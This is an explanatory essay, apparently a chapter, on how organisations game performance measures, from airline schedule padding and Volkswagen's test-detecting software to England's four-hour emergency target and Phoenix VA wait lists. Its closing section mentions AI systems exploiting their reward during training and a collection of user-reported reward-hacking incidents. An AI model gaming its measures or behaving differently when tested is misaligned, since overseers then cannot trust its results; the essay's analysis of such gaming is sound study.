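Since 1987 the US Department of Transportation has required large airlines to report their arrival times, and it ranks them each month by the share of flights that arrive on time. The American Economic Association's *How do firms respond to quality disclosure requirements?* (2015) explains that a flight counts as on time if it reaches the gate less than 15 minutes after its scheduled arrival. Airlines set their own schedules, so they can improve their records by publishing longer flight times, a practice called schedule padding.

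*Where did the time go?* (Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem, 2018) gives the example of Delta's flights from Albuquerque to Atlanta. The last row of the table follows from the 15-minute rule.

| Minutes from gate to gate | 1997 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average scheduled time | 167 | 183 |
| Average actual time | 170 | 174 |
| Longest flight that counts as on time after a punctual departure | 181 | 197 |

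In 1997, the average flight took three minutes longer than scheduled. In 2017, it took four minutes longer than it had in 1997, but nine minutes less than scheduled. A 190-minute flight that left on time would have arrived late in 1997 but on time in 2017.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 43 million domestic flights, on routes that the same airlines served throughout those 21 years. Scheduled times rose by 8.1%. Padding accounted for 4.1 percentage points of the increase, extra time on the ground for 3.4 and extra time in the air for 0.6.

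To find out why padding had grown, they modelled the scheduled time as

*T* = *μ* + *z* · *σ*

Here *μ* is the flight's average duration over the previous two years, *σ* is its standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies), and *z* depends on the share of flights the airline wants to arrive by the scheduled time. Suppose a flight takes 150 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 12. If the airline wants half its flights to arrive by the scheduled time, it sets *z* at 0 and publishes 150 minutes. If it wants 80% to do so, it sets *z* at 0.84 and publishes 160. If congestion then raises the standard deviation to 18, the airline has to publish 165 minutes to stay at 80%.

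The airline chooses to add the first ten minutes, and adds the last five because flights have become less predictable. In the real data, flights had not become significantly less predictable, and Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 95% of the growth in padding to the airlines' choice, which they call strategic padding.

Strategic padding can be a response to passengers' preferences rather than gaming. In the model, an airline also aims for a higher on-time rate if its passengers come to dislike delays more. *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets* (Forbes, Lederman and Wither, 2019) provides better evidence that publishing the figures causes padding. Three airlines that newly had to report lengthened their schedules by 1.4 minutes on average, and competitors on the same routes added about 2.3 minutes. Actual flight times did not change, yet the on-time performance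 of the airlines that had already been reporting improved by 15%.

Estimates of total padding vary. *Do Airlines Pad Their Schedules?* (Forbes, Yuan and Lederman, 2018) found that schedules were about 8 minutes longer in 2016 than in 1990 for the same airline, route and month, but that flights had also become slower. *Flight landed early?* (Chen, 2019) found that airlines allowed about 4 minutes more cushion than two decades earlier. *Harvard researcher unearths data airlines don't want you to notice* (Roytburg, 2025) reports a much higher estimate by Maxwell Tabarrok, a doctoral student in economics, who put average padding at 20 minutes and the cost in passengers' time at roughly $6 billion a year. The 20-minute figure is hard to reconcile with the data of Zhang and colleagues, in which the average scheduled time in 2017 exceeded the average actual time by only 5.3 minutes. Definitions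 may explain part of the gap, since some analysts measure padding from the shortest time a flight could take instead of the average.

Padding can also help passengers, who plan around the scheduled arrival. A longer but realistic timetable helps them make connections and arrange to be met. On the Albuquerque route, the first few minutes of padding only corrected a schedule that had been too short. John Grant, an analyst at the air travel data company OAG, told Chen that heavier traffic and worse weather had made the old schedules harder to keep. Travel Weekly's *Airlines accused of padding out schedules* mentions another explanation, that airlines fly more slowly to save fuel.

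These arguments justify longer timetables, but a higher on-time rate still isn't proof of better service. In 2018, fewer than 10% of the routes Chen examined took longer than scheduled, but 58% would have been late by the schedules of 15 years earlier. Airlines may also have a financial motive. An editor at the British consumer magazine *Which?* pointed out to *The Times* that a longer schedule can reduce the number of delays for which airlines owe compensation.

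Competition seems to limit padding, presumably because passengers compare advertised flight times when they have a choice. Zhang and colleagues found that airlines already on a route tended to shorten their scheduled flight times when another airline started flying it, and to lengthen them when one left.

### Hurrying the flights near the threshold

Airlines set their schedules months in advance, but employees can also improve the on-time rate on the day. A flight that lands nine minutes after its scheduled arrival and normally needs six minutes to taxi to the gate will be 15 minutes late and count as delayed. If the ground crew saves one minute, the flight counts as on time. Saving a minute on a flight that is an hour late does not affect the ranking.

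Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011), in *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, looked for gaming in the taxi times of American airlines. In February 1995, Continental Airlines began paying every full-time employee $65 for each month it placed in the top five of the ten airlines then in the ranking. In the first three years of the scheme, Continental flights heading for a delay of 15 to 16 minutes had taxi times about 13% shorter than those heading for a delay of less than 10 minutes. They also taxied faster than flights with much longer delays. TWA introduced a similar bonus in 1996, with similar results. The reported delays bunched just below the 15-minute threshold.

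Forbes and colleagues found evidence that some of these minutes came from faster taxiing and some from false reporting. Staff probably still recorded the arrival times of some planes by hand, and could write down a 15-minute delay as 14.

They found no gaming of this kind at airlines that paid no bonus, or at three airlines that introduced bonuses after 2000. To earn those later bonuses, staff usually had to bring the airline into first or second place among 17 or more. Continental's employees had earned their bonus in 10 of the first 12 months, whereas two of the three later schemes paid nothing in their first year. A public ranking alone was evidently not enough to make ground crews hurry particular flights. Padding doesn't depend on motivating crews, because managers set the timetable.

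In simulations, hurrying flights near the threshold could move an airline up the ranking by at least one place. Forbes and colleagues found no evidence that this delayed other flights, but could not rule it out.

### Trains that drop out of the figures

Railways can raise their punctuality by running fewer late trains, and one way to do that is to cancel them. Deutsche Bahn, Germany's state-owned railway, counts a long-distance train as late if it arrives more than six minutes after the scheduled time, and leaves cancelled trains out of the calculation. An invented example shows the effect:

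| | All trains run | Ten late trains cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Trains scheduled | 100 | 100 |
| On time | 60 | 60 |
| Late | 40 | 30 |
| Published punctuality | 60% | 66.7% |
| Share of scheduled trains that ran on time | 60% | 60% |

Passengers on the ten cancelled trains get home later than they would have on a late train, but their delay no longer counts towards the figure. Similarly, the simulated car that waited forever on the slip road raised the average speed of the other cars.

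A late train can also skip stops, or turn round before the end of its route so that it starts the return journey on time. German railway staff call turning round early the "Pofalla-Wende" (Pofalla turn), after a former Deutsche Bahn executive. Where a railway measures punctuality at stations, the stops a train misses don't count as late arrivals. Passengers for those stops may have to take another train, which will count as punctual if it keeps to its own timetable.

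In September 2025 the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, citing internal memoranda and staff group chats, reported that Deutsche Bahn was cancelling trains that could have run, in order to improve its punctuality statistics. Logan's *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats* summarises the two main examples. The company cancelled a delayed express at Cologne on 11 September and a train from Munich to Hamburg on 16 September. The official reason for the second cancellation was a staff shortage, but according to the chats it was punctuality. Employees told *Der Spiegel* that both trains carried on to their destinations without passengers.

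The magazine also alleged that senior managers had approved such cancellations, according to NPR's *Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst* (2025). Mario Reiß, chairman of the train drivers' union GDL, said that leaving trains out of the figures had long been an "open secret" among staff, according to osna.fm's *Train Punctuality*.

Deutsche Bahn denied that it generally cancelled usable trains to improve its statistics, but acknowledged that it sometimes ended a service early when this made sense. It said that it also had to limit delays to other trains, and that passengers had alternatives in both of the reported cases. It told NPR that it did not embellish its data, and objected that the report was based on dispatchers' chat messages rather than the data behind the statistics. This objection doesn't address the main allegation, because if dispatchers cancel a train and record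 the cancellation correctly, the punctuality figure still rises even though the data are accurate.

The argument about other trains is better, because a very late train can hold up several behind it, and taking it out of service may help more passengers than it harms. The direct statistical gain from one cancellation is also very small. If 500 of a day's 800 trains are on time, cancelling one late train raises punctuality from 62.5% to 62.6%. However, an empty train takes up as much track as a full one. If the two trains really ran empty to their destinations, cancelling them could have helped other trains only by saving time at the stops or by changing the route.

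Any gaming of Deutsche Bahn's punctuality figures did not hide the decline in service. The published punctuality of its long-distance trains fell from 78.5% in 2017 to 62.5% in 2024, and was 58.7% in the first half of 2026, according to *In Germany, Deutsche Bahn train cancellations rise to a two-year high*. In the same six months, 8% of long-distance trains did not run or covered only part of their route, three percentage points more than a year earlier, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsche Bahn* (2026). If all of these trains had been cancelled completely and counted as late, punctuality would have been about 54%. The increase in cancellations is not by itself evidence of manipulation, because broken trains and a worn-out network also cause them.

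A punctuality figure can reasonably leave out cancellations. Kompetenzcenter Integraler Taktfahrplan NRW's *Q4 2025 Faktenblatt SPNV Qualität NRW Pünktlichkeit*, a fact sheet on regional trains in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, excludes them because the state assesses them separately. Anyone who looks at both figures can see when a railway improves its punctuality by cancelling more trains. This may go unnoticed if managers, ministers and newspapers pay attention only to punctuality.

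Germany is now considering a more open way to have fewer late trains, which is to schedule fewer trains. Clean Energy Wire's *German rail operator weighs fewer trains in bid to improve punctuality* (2026) quotes Enak Ferlemann, a supervisory board member of Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, who gave the example of running one reliable long-distance train an hour between Berlin and Hamburg instead of two. Someone arriving at a random time would then wait 30 minutes on average instead of 15, but the punctuality figure would not include the extra wait.

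Such a plan would not be gaming if the remaining trains really became more reliable. That is possible, because 10% of trains in 2025 ran on routes operating at more than 115% of capacity. But Dirk Flege of the rail lobby group Allianz pro Schiene argues that punctuality could get even worse, because overcrowded trains cannot depart on time. Either way, passengers would see the reduced service in the timetable before they travelled, which was not true of the cancellations in September 2025.

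### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

American regulators tested a car's exhaust in a laboratory on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. Carmakers knew the test conditions in advance. Volkswagen's diesel cars could run cleanly, but only with worse performance and fuel economy, so the company's engineers designed software, known as a defeat device, that kept the exhaust clean during tests but not on the road.

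The software first checked the car's sensors for signs of a test. For example, The Autopian explains that if the wheels turn for some time while the steering wheel stays still, the car is probably on rollers. The software made full use of the emissions equipment when it detected a test, and otherwise switched to a mode that bypassed the equipment, which improved performance and fuel economy. In that mode the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. According to the Justice Department, as reported by Automotive Fleet, employees disagreed about the project at a meeting during its development.

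Volkswagen later refined the method. As the cars aged, customers made more warranty claims for the emissions equipment, and in 2014 the company offered a software update as a fix. According to the indictment described in The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Updated Emissions Cheat in 2014, Hid It From EPA and CARB* (2016), the update actually let the software use the steering wheel's angle to recognise tests more accurately.

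| American cars | Nitrogen oxide emissions, at most |
|---|---|
| 2.0-litre diesels, model years 2009–2015 | 40 times the limit |
| 3.0-litre diesels, model years 2009–2016 | 9 times the limit |

The multiples come from the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. They are maximums, so they cannot be used to calculate the total pollution. The EPA at first accused Volkswagen only over 3.0-litre cars from model year 2014 onwards, but company officials then admitted that the device had been in all its 3.0-litre cars since 2009. The government's civil complaint covered nearly 600,000 vehicles in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. Volkswagen put the number of affected cars worldwide at about 11 million.

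Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to charges that included misleading regulators and customers and destroying documents, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty*. The department's *United States v. Volkswagen* reports that IAV, an engineering firm that helped to design and test the software, agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $35 million.

The software behaved differently when it detected a test, but this was not reward hacking, because engineers knowingly wrote the rules and the software did not learn them in pursuit of a score. The software also did not tamper with the measuring instruments, which correctly recorded clean exhaust. The laboratory test covered too little of what cars do, like the proxy in the traffic simulator that measured speed only near the merge. Regulators have since added emissions tests on the road.

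### Yellow lights and camera fines

A yellow light has to last long enough for drivers who are too close to stop. If a car travels at speed *v*, and its driver takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. A driver at exactly that distance who keeps going reaches the junction after

*t* + *v*/2*a*

seconds. At 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second), with one second to react and moderate braking at 3 metres per second squared, this comes to 3.2 seconds. With a yellow light of only 3 seconds, a driver between about 40 and 43 metres from the junction can neither stop comfortably nor get there before the light turns red. A city that fines drivers for running red lights makes money from that gap, so it has a reason not to close it.

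The City of Chicago's *Red Light Camera Enforcement* gives a yellow light time of 3 seconds for streets with a speed limit of 30 mph or lower. In the spring of 2014, the city began to accept camera tickets from junctions where the yellow light had lasted only 2.9 seconds. The ABA Journal's *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets...* reports that this produced 77,000 extra tickets at $100 each, or $7.7 million if every driver paid. The city had changed the minimum yellow time for a valid ticket and, as far as is known, not the lights themselves, although the article's headline refers to shorter yellow lights. Recorded violations therefore rose without any change in how people drove. The city made the change without announcing it, while it was switching camera contractors during a corruption investigation, and later agreed to go back to 3 seconds.

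It is not clear that this was gaming. Chicago's inspector general, Joe Ferguson, harshly criticised the management of the camera programme but found no evidence that the city intended anything "nefarious or unfair". Streetsblog Chicago's *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib's Red Light Cam Spin* (2014) adds that Ferguson thought the ticketed drivers had basically deserved their fines, because they had driven through a red light. That is fair to a driver who could have stopped, but less fair to one who was 41 metres away when the light changed.

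Chicago transport officials had not known about the sudden jumps in red light camera tickets that the *Chicago Tribune* discovered at some junctions. The jumps partly prompted the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Red Light Camera Program Management* (2014), which found that the city could at that time demonstrate likely causes at only three of the twelve junctions in question. Either poor supervision or greed could explain such jumps. The dispute has continued, and WBEZ's *Are Chicago's shorter yellow lights unsafe, or just unfair?* (2022) reports criticism of tickets from junctions where the yellow light still fell slightly short of 3 seconds. Many traffic engineers think that even 3 seconds is too short.

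### False traffic data

In the cases so far, organisations improved the figures others used to judge them. Outsiders can also tamper with the signal of a system that directs traffic by feeding it false data.

In early 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of a walk through the city with a handcart containing 99 second-hand smartphones, all running Google Maps. The app estimates traffic from the movement of phones, so many phones moving together at walking pace can register as a traffic jam. The video shows nearly empty streets turning red on the map. Google responded good-humouredly that such creative uses helped it to improve its maps. Weckert did the gaming, as an art project, rather than any machine learning system optimising its own reward. The video did not measure the effect on traffic, so it is unknown how many drivers, if any, took a different route.

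Adaptive traffic lights, which adjust their timing to the vehicles they detect, have a similar weakness. Qi Alfred Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, studied a system that relies on position and speed messages from cars. In their simulations, the system reduced total delay by 26.6% compared with ordinary lights when all the messages were true, but false messages from a single vehicle then increased delay by up to 68.1%. If ordinary lights cause 100 hours of delay, the adaptive system reduces this to about 73, and the false messages can raise it to as much as 123, which is worse for drivers than having no adaptive system. The controller calculated its timings with a fixed method, not a learned one, and worked as designed on the data it received. The researchers were testing the system to expose the flaw,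 and their study did not involve an attack on real traffic lights.

### Counting interventions in driverless cars

Companies that test driverless cars on public roads usually begin with a human in the driver's seat who can take over. For years California required them to publish how often the human did so, which the state calls a "disengagement". Journalists and investors often used the reports to rank companies by distance driven per disengagement.

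The result depends heavily on where the cars drive. Suppose a company's cars need an intervention every 1,000 kilometres in the city centre and every 20,000 kilometres on motorways:

| 100,000 km of testing | Expected interventions | Distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Half in the city, half on motorways | 52.5 | 1,905 km |
| One tenth in the city, the rest on motorways | 14.5 | 6,897 km |

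The second figure is more than three times as good, although the software is identical. The company has also learned less, because it has tested its cars less where they have trouble. A hospital that avoids very ill patients raises its survival rate in the same way.

Companies also have some freedom over what to count. California's definition of a disengagement covers failures of the technology and situations in which safety requires the driver to take over. Companies have to judge whether safety required it, since nobody knows what the car would have done next. A careful driver who takes over early makes the software look worse than one who waits. A company that wanted a better figure could tell its drivers to wait longer, which would make testing more dangerous. These are incentives, not documented cases of manipulation. Waymo, whose figures were among the best, publicly criticised the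 measure in 2020 as a poor guide to what its cars could do.

The measure also loses its meaning as the technology advances, because a car with no one in the driver's seat has no driver to take over, although staff may still help it remotely. In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the disengagement reports with reports on system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it relaxed some of the requirements in June 2025.

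Crash counts are closer to what people care about than intervention counts, and harder to lower by changing the definition. But the federal order does not require companies to report how far their fleets drive, so a company with many reported crashes may simply have many cars on the road. Outsiders need mileage figures from the companies to calculate crash rates, and they also need to know which roads the cars used to compare those rates fairly.

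## What happened when public services were judged by targets?

In 2001 the English health service came under a system that Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror". The government gave health care organisations a yearly rating of zero to three stars, based on about 50 measures, of which a few key targets mattered most. It published the ratings to shame the worst performers, and a manager who missed a target could lose their job.

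### The four-hour target in emergency departments

One key target required emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. According to official figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, although more people were coming for treatment.

Some hospitals met the target in ways that did little for patients. Bevan and Hood report that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during the weeks in which the government measured performance. Some left patients in ambulances outside until the department was confident it could deal with them within four hours. This delayed the start of the clock and kept the ambulances from answering other calls. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for each emergency patient they admitted,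 and some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

The extra staff changed the quantity being measured, but only during the period that counted towards the target. Holding patients outside and renaming trolleys changed when and how hospitals recorded a case. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some tampered with their records to meet this target. Accurately recorded response times should tail off gradually after the most common value, but inspectors found a spike at eight minutes in some services. The inspectors also found evidence that a third of services had "corrected" late responses to make them look punctual.

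Nobody audited these data systematically, so evidence of gaming came piecemeal from inspections, spot checks and surveys. Officially, 96% of patients in 2004/05 spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, though probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

### How the same target reduced deaths

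Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied how the target affected patients' health, using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the government required 95% of patients to leave within four hours. A hospital that missed the target in any week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average patient.

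Departures bunched heavily just before four hours. The target covered every public hospital and no systematic earlier records existed, so Gruber and colleagues could not measure its effect by comparing these hospitals with others that had no target, or with their own earlier performance. They used the bunching instead. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of patients who left before 180 minutes or after 400, and used it to estimate how many would have left at each point in between without a deadline. The difference between this curve and the real numbers showed how many patients staff had moved from after the deadline to before it.

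Estimating the effect on deaths also requires accounting for differences between patients, because those who stay longer tend to be sicker. Suppose that without the deadline, 1,000 patients would have left in the fourth hour, and 25 of them would have died within a month. The deadline causes 500 others to leave in that hour instead of later, of whom 20 would have died within a month anyway. Even if the deadline has no effect on anyone's health, the death rate among patients who leave in the fourth hour rises from 2.5% to 3%, since 45 of the 1,500 die. If only 39 die, the deadline has prevented six deaths.

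With this correction, Gruber and colleagues found that the target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average. Stays fell by about 59 minutes for patients whom staff moved before the deadline instead of after it. Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, but the proportional reduction had shrunk to about 3% after a year. A 2019 draft of the study estimated that 17,800 patients survived at least 30 days in 2012/13 because of the target.

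The calculation assumes that the patients staff hurried were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. If staff had picked the healthier ones, the deadline would appear to save lives even if it did not. The hurried patients did not differ noticeably in age or how often they came by ambulance. Their medical histories were slightly worse, which would, if anything, make the estimate too low.

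The study also found gaming. Admissions to a ward rose by about 12%, but patients received no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital. Many of the extra admissions were apparently placeholders that ended the measured wait, and they helped raise the government's costs by about 5%.

Admissions might still have saved lives because patients were watched more closely. To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared groups of patients for whom the target had changed one factor much more than the other.

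| Comparison | Reduction in waiting | Extra admissions | Reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe rather than mild diagnoses | Larger | About the same | Larger |
| Crowded rather than quiet wards | Similar | Fewer | About the same |

Deaths fell most where waits fell most, whether or not admissions had risen. In a summary on VoxEU, the researchers caution that this pattern does not prove cause and effect. A causal link is medically plausible, however, because death rates fell most among patients with conditions that need fast treatment, such as blood poisoning and stroke, while deaths from cancer did not fall significantly. A later study of more than 5 million English patients, described in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*, found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival.

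The same deadline could therefore lead to both gaming and better care. When a patient had been in the department for three and a half hours, a doctor could order a scan sooner, admit the patient to a ward unnecessarily, or do both. Faster diagnoses saved some lives, although the unnecessary admissions wasted money. Recording false times would have saved nobody, but this seems to have been rare in the later period. False times tend to end in certain digits too often, and Gruber and colleagues used this pattern to estimate that staff had miscoded less than 1% of records.

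### Waiting lists at US veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, set a target of 14 days for new appointments. In 2014 whistleblowers, including two doctors, alleged that the VA hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, was hiding much longer waits. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) checked a sample of 226 first appointments against medical records.

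| First primary care appointment | Reported by the hospital | Found by inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share who waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

One of the two main ways staff could shorten the official wait was to change how they recorded a case. The VA measured the wait from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to be seen. If a veteran called on 1 March wanting to be seen that day and the first free appointment was on 10 June, a scheduler could enter 10 June as the desired date, making the official wait zero instead of 101 days. The inspectors' final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), says that 30 of the 79 employees interviewed about scheduling admitted to entering wrong dates that produced zero-day waits.

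The other way was to choose which cases counted. Veterans entered the statistics only when staff made an appointment for them or put them on the official electronic waiting list. About 1,400 people were on that list in April 2014, but the inspectors found more than 3,500 others who were missing from it, many of whom were on unofficial lists. Some schedulers kept printouts of patients' requests in their desks for days or weeks.

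A second measure, the number of days until a doctor's third free appointment, failed in a similar way. It fell from 231 days in October 2012 to about 12 in August 2013. Part of the early fall was real, because the hospital moved patients with distant appointments to earlier ones. Later, staff held back new requests instead of booking them, which left the calendars emptier. By August about 1,200 veterans were on the electronic list without an appointment. One employee complained in an email that the hospital was making veterans wait 6 to 20 weeks just to have an appointment created.

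Doctors' pay depended partly on this measure, and the hospital's director received an $8,495 bonus after claiming large improvements. She reported that half of new patients had received an appointment within 14 days, but the inspectors put the figure for that financial year at about 13%. The VA later took back the bonus.

The inspectors examined the records of 3,409 veterans and found that 28 had experienced clinically significant delays in care linked to access or scheduling. Six of the 28 had died, but the inspectors could not establish that late care had caused the deaths.

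The inspectors opened investigations at 93 sites and confirmed that manipulation was widespread beyond Phoenix. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Access Audit* (2014) surveyed schedulers across the country, and 13% said someone had instructed them to enter a date other than the one the veteran had requested. Some of these instructions may have been legitimate, since a doctor's choice of date could override the patient's, and the hastily designed questionnaire did not distinguish legitimate instructions from improper ones. The audit also called the 14-day target "simply not attainable" because there were too few appointments for the growing demand. After the scandal, the VA removed the target from employees' performance contracts.

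### Teachers who changed pupils' answers

Schools can raise test scores by tampering with the answer sheets. *Rotten Apples*, a 2003 paper by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, describes a method for detecting this from two signs of cheating. Jacob and Levitt applied the method to eight years of multiple-choice tests in Chicago's public schools.

The first is a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall. Pupils keep much of what a good teacher has taught them, but an altered answer sheet does not help them the next year. Each class gets a score of

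(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

where the ranks run from 0 for the smallest gain in the city to 1 for the largest. A class ranked 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71. If its second rank is 0.50, it scores 1.15.

The second sign is an unusual pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to change many pupils' answers to the same run of questions, which leaves a block of identical answers. The method also checks for pupils who miss easy questions but get hard ones right, and for classes whose answers agree unusually closely, especially when they do so on only some of the questions.

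Either sign can have an innocent explanation, but in honest classes the two are almost unrelated. If they were completely unrelated, only 0.25% of classes (5% of 5%) would be in the top 5% on both. The actual figure for a given subject was 1.1%. From this excess, Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year.

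In 2002 the school authorities let them test the method. A few weeks after the regular tests, selected classes took another version of the tests under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table gives the average reading gains since the previous year, except that the figures for randomly chosen classes combine reading and mathematics.

| Type of class | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
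|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Smaller gains and suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected classes lost more than half their gains, while the classes with apparently good teachers kept theirs. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003) reports that the authorities then investigated 29 cases.

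The method rarely flags good teachers but misses many who cheat moderately. In simulations, it detected fewer than 60% of teachers who corrected six answers for half the class. It flagged only 2% of honest teachers whose pupils had improved by the same amount.

### Crimes recorded as less serious or not at all

Police forces, like schools, can produce the figures that others use to judge them. Officers continued the practice Campbell described of moving offences into less serious classes. In 2015 the Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general estimated that the department had classified more than 25,000 aggravated assaults as minor offences between 2008 and 2014. In England and Wales, the police inspectorate compared reports from the public with the crimes forces had recorded and estimated in 2014 that police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year.

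Both cases involved whether and how officers recorded a crime. Logs of calls to the police now partly supply the independent record that Campbell's examples lacked. They can reveal that a crime is missing from the records, but not why. The English inspectors blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules as well as pressure to meet targets, so only some of the 19% counts as gaming. Mistakes that mostly make offences look less serious suggest gaming, since confused officers should sometimes err in the other direction.

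### Blue-sky days in China

From 2000, China published a daily air pollution index for its major cities and used it to evaluate local governments. A day with an index of 100 or less was a "blue sky day". According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, by Chen, Jin and colleagues, a city needed at least 80% blue sky days to qualify for a national environmental award from 2003, and 85% from 2007. The higher standard requires 311 days a year. A city with 305 could therefore meet it without improving its air, by reporting an index of 100 or less on six days when the true figure was slightly higher.

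*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) looked for signs of manipulation in the pollution levels that cities reported between 2001 and 2010. Weather and traffic affect pollution regardless of where the threshold is set, so accurate reports should show about as many days just above it as just below. About half of the cities had a suspicious gap between the two. Irregular reports were more likely on days when they were hardest to detect.

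Officials could have produced the gap either by changing the figures, which is tampering, or by closing factories on days when the index was close to 100. Later evidence suggests they changed the figures. Greenstone, He and colleagues report that when China introduced automatic monitors, reported pollution rose, but satellites detected no change in the air.

Officials can also tamper with the instruments. In late October 2016, police in Xi'an arrested five local environmental officials for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors, among other acts of sabotage. The yarn catches dust before it reaches the instrument, so a detector that works perfectly can still show clean air. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) adds that China's top court and prosecutors made tampering with monitoring equipment a crime that December, and describes a new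 industry of consultants who specialised in falsifying emissions data.

### When gaming is most likely

Most of these cases involve a sharp threshold, such as four hours, eight minutes, 14 days or an index of 100. As with the 15-minute rule for flights, a small change near the threshold earns the whole reward. Thresholds also discourage people from doing better than required. Bevan and Hood quote a saying that a wise Soviet factory director fulfils 105% of the plan but never 125%, since next year's plan would demand more. But thresholds may be over-represented in the evidence, because gaming near them produces bunching that is easy to detect, while inflating every figure by 3% leaves no such pattern.

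Heavier penalties also seem to encourage gaming. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon stopped promoting pupils with very low scores to the next grade. Cheating then increased in weak classes but not significantly in strong ones, which had little to fear. For a class well below average, the two policies together raised the rate of cheating in a given subject by about one percentage point, from a typical 1.1%. The city did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during those years, so the threat of doing so was apparently enough.

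Who does the measuring also matters. In Chicago, cheating was about 50% more common when teachers gave the test to their own pupils. Schedulers in Phoenix entered the waiting times on which their superiors' bonuses depended, and Chinese cities reported their own pollution. English hospitals also recorded their own waiting times, yet very few of the later records appear to be false.

The English hospitals and Phoenix also differed in whether staff could meet the target honestly. Emergency doctors could often save half an hour by ordering tests sooner. Schedulers in Phoenix had no way to add doctors, so falsifying the wait was often the only way to reach 14 days. This explanation rests on comparing two very different services, but it fits the VA's finding that its target was unattainable.

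### Can a gamed target still do good?

The main argument for targets is that public services may perform even worse without them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services to England's but did not adopt its star ratings. In March 2003, almost no patients in England had waited more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Waiting times in those three countries had not generally improved. Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, has "no doubt" that the policy known as "targets and terror" worked in England.

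These figures come from the hospitals themselves, and some hospitals falsified them. England's National Audit Office found that nine hospital organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. This is serious, but cheating on this scale seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between the countries. Patients' accounts also suggest some real progress in emergency care. The share who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05.

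Targets can also shift harm to patients who aren't counted. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and a parliamentary committee thought the true number was probably higher. The study by Gruber and colleagues would not detect such losses because it tracks deaths among people who came to an emergency department. It also leaves out anyone who died at home because the nearest ambulance was queuing outside a hospital.

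Bevan and Hood concluded in 2006 that nobody knew how much of England's improvement was real. They still did not recommend abolishing targets, because the alternatives also had well-known problems. The later evidence on deaths strengthens the case for the four-hour target, but Gruber and colleagues estimated that it cost $43,000 per year of life saved, slightly above the usual British limit of about $42,000. Their estimate counts the extra payments to hospitals and assumes that the benefit lasted one year. Meeting the deadline with fewer placeholder admissions would have achieved the same benefit for less money.

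## Do AI systems already in use game their measures?

People gamed the measures in the English hospitals, the Chicago schools and the Phoenix clinics. As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an AI system in a hospital, transport network or government office finding a loophole in its measure on its own. In the closest cases, people used software to raise a figure, or a system exploited its reward during training rather than with real patients.

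This is weak evidence that such gaming doesn't happen. A hospital that discovered it would have little reason to publish it, and most public reports about misbehaving AI come from programmers. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user-reported incidents, 217 of which a language model labelled as reward hacking. They come from websites such as GitHub and Hacker News, where a hospital clerk would be unlikely to post. The site warns that the reports are unverified. They also can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody counted the occasions on which nothing went wrong.

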